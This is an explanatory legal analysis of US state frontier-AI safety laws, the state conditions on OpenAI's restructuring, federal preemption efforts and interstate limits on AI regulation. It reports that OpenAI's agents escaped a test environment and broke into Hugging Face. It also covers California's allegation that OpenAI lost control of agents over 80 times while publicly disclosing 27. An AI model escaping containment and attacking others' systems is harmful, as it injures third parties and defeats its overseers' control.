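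On the current texts, Davis Wright Tremaine has the stronger argument. The three laws define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost the same words, and they require a framework to cover almost the same topics. One framework can therefore satisfy all three states, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all of the ordinary deadlines. Some work is still duplicated, because a developer must file three incident reports instead of one, complete two registrations and pay two sets of fees. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford that. The audit is an extra cost, but only one state requires it, so no company has to reconcile competing audit rules.

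The laws also include provisions to avoid conflict with federal and local rules. California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois will accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. California bars its cities and counties from adding rules on catastrophic risk, and the Illinois Senate's version does the same. Both legislatures evidently saw some merit in the argument against multiple regulators, at least for local governments. The White House and some members of Congress want to apply that argument to the states, and companies may also claim that three sets of rules burden interstate commerce.

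The objection will become stronger if the laws diverge. New York's office can add requirements by regulation, and California is preparing mandatory standards that the other two states lack. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), predicts that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Even identical laws could produce different results. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the three attorneys general could interpret the same ambiguous sentence in a company's framework differently, and courts in the three states could disagree about whether the company had broken its commitment.

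### Weak penalties

A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and much less for the biggest. The fine alone would not deter a company that stood to gain $50 million by releasing a model a month early. The original New York penalties and the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 would have been stronger deterrents, though still small for a company the size of Google.

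The maximum applies to each violation, so a company that repeatedly ignored its framework could owe much more. New York and Illinois also triple the maximum after the first violation. But none of the laws specifies how to count violations when, for example, a company skips a promised safety test on a model that it then runs for a year. Florida's penalties raise the same question, but a court is less likely to find thousands of violations in one missing test than in many users' interactions with ChatGPT.

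The published documents may matter more than the fines. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a framework can become evidence in a lawsuit brought by someone other than the state enforcing the law. A family suing for negligence could cite a precaution that a developer publicly promised to take but skipped. Another state's attorney general could argue that the promise was deceptive, as Florida does with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

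## Safety conditions Delaware and California placed on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, a month after California enacted SB 53, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to promise that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to block the release of a dangerous model. None of the three frontier laws gives a state that power. The attorneys general relied on their authority to supervise charities rather than on an AI statute.

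### A charity has no shareholders

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up the for-profit subsidiary that developed ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of that business, partly to attract investors.

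Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company for wasting its money. A charity has no shareholders, so if a food bank's directors sell its warehouse to a friend at half price, the people who rely on the food usually can't sue. The state attorney general can sue instead. Delaware's elected attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

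California had authority because the nonprofit operates there. The state's charity supervision act lets the attorney general protect the assets of a charity that does business or holds assets in California, even if it is incorporated elsewhere. The Delaware and California attorneys general could both sue if they objected to the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

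Such a lawsuit would probably have been about money as well as the mission. Control of a company as valuable as OpenAI is a charitable asset, so the nonprofit could not give it away. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen valued that control at $30 billion or more. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the deal.

Delaware's attorney general opened her review in October 2024. The following April, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). By then it had already dropped its original plan under pressure from both attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would instead control a new public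 benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns.

### What OpenAI promised

The Foundation controls the company through "Class N" shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to let other shareholders vote for directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its 26% stake. But under the memorandum of understanding between the California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI, the Foundation keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

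The most important promises concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing and releasing models. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend the board's meetings and receives the same information as its members.

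The committee already had this power, so the states mainly made it harder to take away. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop OpenAI from training a model, as Florida wants a court to do. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training. But the committee's approval right covers safety practices in "model development", so it could reasonably refuse to approve a training run in an insecure test environment.

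A second group of promises governs how the company's directors make decisions. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public benefit, but on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. If another two months of testing would cost the company $1 billion in sales, they may not count that loss as a reason to skip the testing.

This is an unusually strict rule for a for-profit company, but it has gaps. Someone has to decide which decisions concern safety, and a launch date can look purely commercial. The mission is also broad enough to support opposite conclusions. A director who believes a new model will speed up medical research can argue that releasing it early benefits humanity.

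California also negotiated ways to monitor OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own power to appoint directors, or a headquarters move out of California. The notice gives him time to sue, but he has no veto. He can also hire experts to review these plans at the Foundation's expense. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

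Other promises are weaker. OpenAI agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens", which almost any measure would satisfy.

### How the states can enforce the promises

California's memorandum is a contract. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no fines, so if OpenAI broke a promise, a judge would most likely order it to comply. Bonta also made his approval conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so he could renew his objections if he found that the company had misled him. But a court would hesitate to undo the whole restructuring, because investors have relied on it. Microsoft alone received 27% of the new company, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

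The rule about directors is also enforceable under corporate law, because it is part of the company's certificate of incorporation. If the directors ignored the rule, the Foundation could replace them or sue. If the Foundation's own directors did nothing, Jennings could sue them for neglecting the charity.

The states protected the safety committee's power to stop a release, but they can't make the committee use it. If the committee orders OpenAI to hold back a model and the company releases it anyway, OpenAI has broken its agreement and Bonta has a strong case. But if the committee carefully considers worrying test results and approves the release, OpenAI has kept its promises, even if the model later does serious damage. To win, Bonta would have to show that the committee's members neglected their duties or put profit first, and courts rarely second-guess directors who considered a question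 carefully and in good faith.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

The arrangement faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In early November, Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena.

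On November 16, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that have never been tied to a charity. Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the profits from any violations, and orders to change OpenAI's practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

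Those laws probably suit the case better than the 2025 memorandum, in which OpenAI did not promise to keep its test environments secure.

The complaint also raises doubts about how well California's monitoring rights work. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Under the memorandum, OpenAI was supposed to give his office "timely information about its operations" in connection with their regular meetings. Nothing public shows what managers told him at those meetings, but if they had worked well, he would have had less need for subpoenas.

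OpenAI rejects the criticism. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Were the conditions too weak?

When the deal closed, Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Much of the criticism since then has been about who sits on the two boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company on its promises, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine are therefore supposed to supervise the company for the charity and also run it for investors.

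Both states had asked for just two directors who serve only the Foundation, and Kolter is one of them. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has warned of a loss of control over AI, to the other seat. He is a serious choice, but two of the 11 directors can't outvote the other nine.

The critics also doubt that the safety committee, a small group of part-time directors, has the staff it needs. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* claims it does. The lack of such a requirement is one of the best arguments that the deal was too weak, because a committee without its own experts has to rely heavily on the company for information about whether a model is safe.

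Both attorneys general defend the concessions they obtained. Jennings said that "a long and intensive negotiation" had made safety the top priority. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. Their strongest argument is that the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. A lawsuit might have won more, but it could have taken years, and a judge might have let OpenAI go ahead after paying the charity a fair price.

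That is a good reason for the states to have made a deal, but it doesn't explain why they settled for so few independent directors. They could have asked that a majority of the Foundation's directors not sit on the company's board, and that the safety committee have its own budget. Neither demand would have stopped OpenAI from raising money.

### Why the conditions are hard to challenge

OpenAI would have trouble using the usual arguments against state regulation to challenge these conditions, mainly because it agreed to them. The conditions determine who makes safety decisions and on what grounds, but not what ChatGPT may say, so they raise few free speech problems. Delaware was supervising a corporation it had chartered, and California was supervising a charity that operates in the state, so it is also hard to accuse either of interfering in another state's affairs.

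Federal preemption is also a smaller threat. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act blocked consumer protection claims against American Airlines over changes to its frequent flyer program, but not claims that the airline had broken its contract. By that reasoning, a federal law against state AI rules might leave OpenAI's promises in force. The analogy is imperfect, because a state that bargains under threat of a lawsuit acts more like a regulator than a customer. In 2013 the Court held that federal law overrode two terms in the Port of Los Angeles's agreements with trucking companies, because the port had used the threat of criminal penalties to impose them. Neither attorney general threatened OpenAI with criminal penalties.

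A state still can't demand whatever it likes in exchange for its approval. In another 2013 case, a Florida agency refused a landowner a building permit after he declined to pay for work on public wetlands miles away. The Supreme Court held that such demands must be related and proportionate to the project's effects. If courts applied a similar test to charities, the safety conditions would be easy to defend, because OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make AI benefit humanity. Bonta would have more trouble defending the promise to keep the headquarters in California, which looks more like economic development than charity supervision. OpenAI made that promise subject to its directors' legal duties, so it may not be very binding.

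### Why most states can't do the same

After the July attack, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) also subpoenaed OpenAI, including the Foundation, but relied on the state's consumer protection law (Alabama Code section 8-19-9). Alabama had not chartered OpenAI or bargained with it in 2025, so it had no governance promises to enforce.

Even Delaware and California could not easily repeat the deal with another developer. Anthropic, for example, has been a public benefit corporation from the start and has no charitable parent. In Delaware, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of such a company for failing to balance profit against its public benefit, but the company's users can't. Even with a charitable parent, the states could repeat the deal only if the charity's purpose related to safety. If a museum owned an AI company, the attorney general could insist that the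 museum get a fair price for the company but would struggle to justify requiring a committee with power over new models.

The states' leverage also depends on timing. A coalition that includes Economic Security California wants Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. But a public offering would require the 21-day notice only if it changed who controls the company or weakened the Foundation's rights. Bonta can still investigate and sue, but he can no longer withhold approval of the restructuring.

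The deal may also discourage future founders from starting an AI developer as a charity. OpenAI had to negotiate with two states for more than a year because its founders had promised to serve humanity, while competitors that made no such promise could restructure without asking permission.

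## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override most state AI laws with a single statute. Members have tried several times since 2025, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. President Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress, through lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Because the clause barred enforcement, it applied to existing laws as well as new ones. It would have blocked enforcement of California's SB 53 and companion chatbot law, which Newsom signed that autumn. It exempted criminal laws and general laws that treated AI the same as other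 technology with comparable functions.

The bill blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress that June to write transparency rules for AI companies instead.

Senate supporters tied the moratorium to broadband funding, partly to satisfy Senate budget rules, and later offered to shorten it to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated the shorter version, then withdrew her support. Her state had recently given musicians legal protection against AI imitations of their voices. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

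In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that Republican governors objected. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose the idea, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The final bill did not include preemption.

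### A federal safety law in exchange for preemption

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would block some state laws in exchange for a federal safety regime. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the main clause, which would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years. The draft defined development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment".

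*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, so the three states would lose their own versions. California would also lose a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video.

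Many other state laws would survive, including laws of general applicability, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte. A state could therefore still regulate companion chatbots, and an injured user could still sue over a defective product.

The draft defines development broadly, as everything a company does with a model before releasing it. The draft would probably invalidate a state law requiring AI developers to secure their test environments, but California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in would have a good chance of surviving because it relies on general laws.

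Some rules would be hard to classify. For example, a state might require chatbots to respond safely to suicidal teenagers, and a company might be able to comply only by retraining its model. The company would say the state was regulating AI development, while the state would say it was regulating a product on sale. The draft's protection for laws on "offering" AI products supports the state's interpretation, but companies would have good reason to challenge it in court.

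In return for the states' lost authority, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a federally licensed organization to audit them twice a year. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, which none of the three state laws requires. Fines could reach $1 million a day. But developers would have 15 days to report most safety incidents, so New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadlines.

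WLF reports that a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, saying that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) was more sympathetic. It called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws.

The sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would still preempt the three frontier laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers it an improvement on the earlier proposal but says it needs critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

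The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would close the gap that kept SB 53 from covering the Hugging Face break-in. It would require a developer to report losing control of a model, or the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

The bill is less convincing on which companies and models it covers. A developer would face the main transparency duties if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would cover a heavily funded startup with modest sales, which the state laws do not. But federal officials could raise these thresholds and the one for computing power, not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the federal rules to them.

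### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson defending the bill as a set of "sensible policies".

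The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three frontier laws. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to convince a federal court that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk. That risk would have to meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

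Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, a restriction the FRONTIER Act lacks. Florida is asking a state court for something very similar to such a suspension. Nathan Calvin of Encode concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get an order restricting frontier development.

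There is good reason to involve a federal court, because without one a president could use the power to block models against a company he disliked. But the draft would make the judge consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, and Calvin noted that the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. The evaluators would also certify themselves, and the companies they evaluated could pay them.

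After several days of criticism, Anthropic called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In December Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The leaked version is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic will support in 2027, but legislators could still borrow from it.

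### Congress after the midterms

In September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's more serious dangers before the November elections. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

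Trump can veto anything the new Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed this as a chance for light regulation. A compromise would probably resemble the June draft. Trump wants to preempt state laws and many Democrats want strict federal rules, so each side has something to trade. But the Democrats' commission rejected that trade only months ago.

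Democrats can investigate AI companies without Trump's signature. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. California is struggling to get internal records from one developer, and such a committee could demand them from every major developer.

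### Trump's executive order

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, after the attempt to use the defense bill had failed. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a goal of a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gives federal agencies several ways to pursue it:

- The attorney general must create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
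- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it lose some of the remaining money from a $42 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider denying discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws unless those states agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
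- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law on deceptive practices preempts state laws that force AI models to alter truthful answers.

An executive order can't displace state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, treaties and "the Laws of the United States" supreme over state law, and Congress makes those laws. The president can tell federal officials how to use powers they already have, but he can't impose a new rule on the states unless Congress authorizes it. In 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that his instruction did not bind the state. DeSantis was therefore right that Trump needed Congress to override state AI laws nationwide.

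Federal agencies face a similar limit, because their regulations can preempt state law only if Congress gave them power over the subject. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to bar all state net neutrality rules, because the commission lacked authority for such a broad ban. The commission would have even more trouble showing that it may regulate how companies train AI models. A policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission would give courts the agency's view but would not bind them.

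The threat to withhold money could be more effective, since a state may drop a bill rather than risk losing a grant. But the Constitution gives Congress control over spending. In 2018 a federal appeals court in California ruled that Trump could not deny grants to cities over their immigration policies without Congress's approval. A state that lost broadband money over a chatbot law could make the same argument.

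The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and governments' own use of AI, but only from the national law that it directs White House advisers to propose. These exceptions are narrower than news coverage suggests, because nothing in the order stops the task force from challenging a child safety law. States have only the White House's separate assurance, reported by ABC News, that it would not target laws on fraud, consumers or children.

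A leaked draft of the order called SB 53 a burdensome law based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. The final version dropped that passage and named only one state law, Colorado's.

### The challenge to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law concerns discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems that help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a home. Starting June 30, 2026, the law would have required developers of these systems to disclose information and reduce the risk of bias, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026).

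Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, arguing in part that an AI model is expression protected by the First Amendment. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law.

The federal argument against Colorado's law is based on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law requires companies to guard against unintended disparities, such as when a hiring system favors applicants without career gaps and so rejects more women than men. In its announcement, the Justice Department argued that the law therefore compels discrimination, because companies would have to consider applicants' race or sex to even out the results. It also objected that the law exempts some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

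Colorado can answer that a company could often comply by dropping a criterion that has little to do with the job. Federal employment law has restricted unjustified disparities since 1971, and employers have complied without quotas. The exemption for diversity programs is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court has become much more suspicious of such programs.

This claim does not depend on preemption or Trump's order. The department may have chosen it partly because a 1964 civil rights statute lets the federal government join private equal protection cases about race or sex. The claim would be little use against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, which don't regulate discrimination.

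The office of Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told reporters that it would "do our talking in our court papers" (Miami Herald, 2026). The state then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, which xAI would request only after Weiser finished writing the law's regulations (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

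Legislators responded with a compromise bill, SB 26-189. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes the bill as removing mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moving the start date to January 2027. The administration can count that as a success, but it probably didn't achieve it alone. Colorado had already postponed the law once, and officials were preparing to rewrite it when the Justice Department joined the case. Rewriting the law might also end the case before the court rules on the federal argument.

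It is unclear whether the Colorado case was part of the task force's work, because the Justice Department did not say when Axios asked (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In June, ABC News still found no indication that the White House had carried out its threats to sue states or withhold money, presumably because the department had joined a company's lawsuit instead of filing its own. Six months after Trump signed the order, it had led to one known intervention, and legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

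### The White House accord

The administration changed its approach after the summer's security incidents. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If the companies keep these promises, outside auditors will start work about a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. But a company that breaks its promises violates no statute, and the auditors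 must start before the standards are due.

The accord doesn't preempt state law, because a promise to the president isn't a federal law. Even a deliberate federal decision not to regulate something usually doesn't stop states from acting. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed, because the decision not to impose a federal rule didn't prevent states from imposing their own.

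Companies could cite a 2003 case in which the Court blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance policies because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. Congress had not passed those agreements as laws either. But the Court relied on the president's authority over foreign affairs, which doesn't extend to a deal with American companies. An agreement on AI with China would give companies a better argument.

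The accord may still matter in state courts. OpenAI could tell the judge in Highlands County that outside auditors will soon examine its work, which would make Florida's demand for independent guardrails look less urgent. The accord could also help the states, because an attorney general could sue a company for deceiving the public if it advertised its commitment to independent audits and then failed to hire an auditor.

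### Florida's lawsuit under the federal proposals

None of the federal proposals would have ended Florida's suit against OpenAI. The table applies their wording to four kinds of state action.

| State action | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit over false advertising | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Law on children's use of chatbots | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
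| Frontier laws such as SB 53 | Blocked | Replaced by federal rules | Replaced by federal rules |
| State court order halting new models | Probably blocked | Unclear | Blocked if based on catastrophic risk |

Of the three drafts, Anthropic's would be the strongest obstacle to Florida's request to halt development, because it would restrict state courts directly. Even so, most of the lawsuit would probably survive. For example, the claim that OpenAI misled parents rests on FDUTPA, which isn't a law on disclosure, evaluation or incident reporting by AI developers. The draft's exception for child safety would also help Florida defend its demands about minors.

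Florida's request to halt new models would probably fail under Anthropic's draft. The state justifies the request mainly by the danger that humans will lose control of AI, and the draft would bar state courts from acting on that kind of catastrophic risk. If Florida relied instead on the harm that ChatGPT does to teenagers, it would have little reason to stop OpenAI from training models that no teenager can use.

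The June draft leaves the question more open. It would preserve common-law remedies, including public nuisance, but such a clause doesn't always save a state claim. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit that blamed Honda for not installing an airbag in a car, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. The federal safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability, but the Court held that this did not protect claims that would undermine the regulators' plan. OpenAI could argue that an order from one Florida judge would similarly undermine a national system of licensed audits.

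Consumer protection suits are harder to preempt in practice than AI statutes. Congress can block SB 53 by overriding laws that specifically regulate AI development, and few people outside the AI debate would notice. To block Florida's false advertising claim, Congress would have to exempt AI companies from rules that apply to every other seller, which would be much harder to defend to voters.

The words "related to" in the Airline Deregulation Act were enough to preempt state rules on airfare advertising. The same words in a federal AI bill could hurt Florida's case more than a ten-year ban on state AI laws would, so the wording of a preemption clause matters more to a state attorney general than how long it lasts.

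### One national rule or many

Obernolte and Trahan make the best case for a national rule, because they want one that protects people as well as companies. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes. An escaped AI agent can attack a hospital in a state with no frontier law as easily as one in California. A federal statute would protect both hospitals and would bind a developer that avoided operating in the states with the strictest laws.

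Trump's order instead emphasizes the cost to business of "50 different regulatory regimes", especially for startups. This concern is reasonable for laws like Colorado's, which can apply to small companies that build hiring or lending software. It is much less persuasive for the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical and apply mainly to large companies.

Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will pass a weak law and then not revise it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the present floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". Under the draft, for example, New York and Illinois could not keep their 72-hour reporting deadline. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said that a national standard "should protect at least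 as much as it preempts".

By that test the 2025 moratorium failed completely, because it would have blocked many laws and replaced none. The June draft does better on frontier safety, where its audits and fines are stronger than the states'. It still fails for other parts of AI development. It would override California's law on training data, and companies below the frontier thresholds would not have to publish anything in its place. Trahan's office defends this as relief for startups and open-source developers.

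States also worry about who would enforce a national rule. Trahan's office answers that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standard and receive confidential reports, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This is an advantage over the moratorium and Anthropic's draft, because a state could act even if the Justice Department, which has sided with an AI company against Colorado, did not want to.

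Her office goes too far when it compares the arrangement to the Clean Air Act. That law lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution than the federal government does, and lets California seek permission for its own car standards, which other states can copy. The June draft would let states enforce the federal rules on AI development but would bar them from going beyond those rules for three years. That is a long time in this field, since agents went from writing code to breaking into other companies' servers in less than three years.

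Congress could follow the Clean Air Act more closely by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further. Developers would lose the certainty of a single rule, but they would probably face two or three standards rather than fifty, because most states copy one another. Congress could also preempt narrowly, overriding only the state duties that a federal rule replaces. Bullock, who opposed the June draft, wrote that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

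## Whether one state may govern AI development in another

If Congress never overrides state AI laws, the Constitution still limits what one state can do to a developer in another. Florida is testing those limits by asking a judge in Highlands County to halt the development of models that OpenAI's engineers build in San Francisco. Much depends on how the judge words the order. Suppose there are two drafts on the desk:

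- Order A forbids OpenAI to offer people in Florida a new model that an independent evaluator has not certified.
- Order B forbids OpenAI to train an uncertified model in California.

Both respond to the same danger, but order A is probably constitutional and order B probably isn't.

### Power over the company

To issue either order, the judge needs personal jurisdiction over OpenAI. A state statute must authorize that jurisdiction, and it must satisfy due process under the Constitution. Florida relies on its long-arm statute, which covers outsiders who do business in the state. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including thousands in Highlands County.

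Due process requires Florida's claims to be connected to business that OpenAI chose to do in the state. Florida has an easier argument than the plaintiff who sued Ford in Montana, because OpenAI supplies ChatGPT directly to people in Florida, whereas Ford had first sold the crashed car outside Montana.

In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court in California rejected an argument that online companies often make, that they offer the same service everywhere and aim at no state in particular. A Californian who bought athletic wear on his phone accused Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, of secretly installing tracking software. The court held that he could sue in California because Shopify knew that his phone was there. The ruling doesn't bind Florida judges, but its reasoning could apply to OpenAI, which also takes money and data from people whose location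 it can usually work out.

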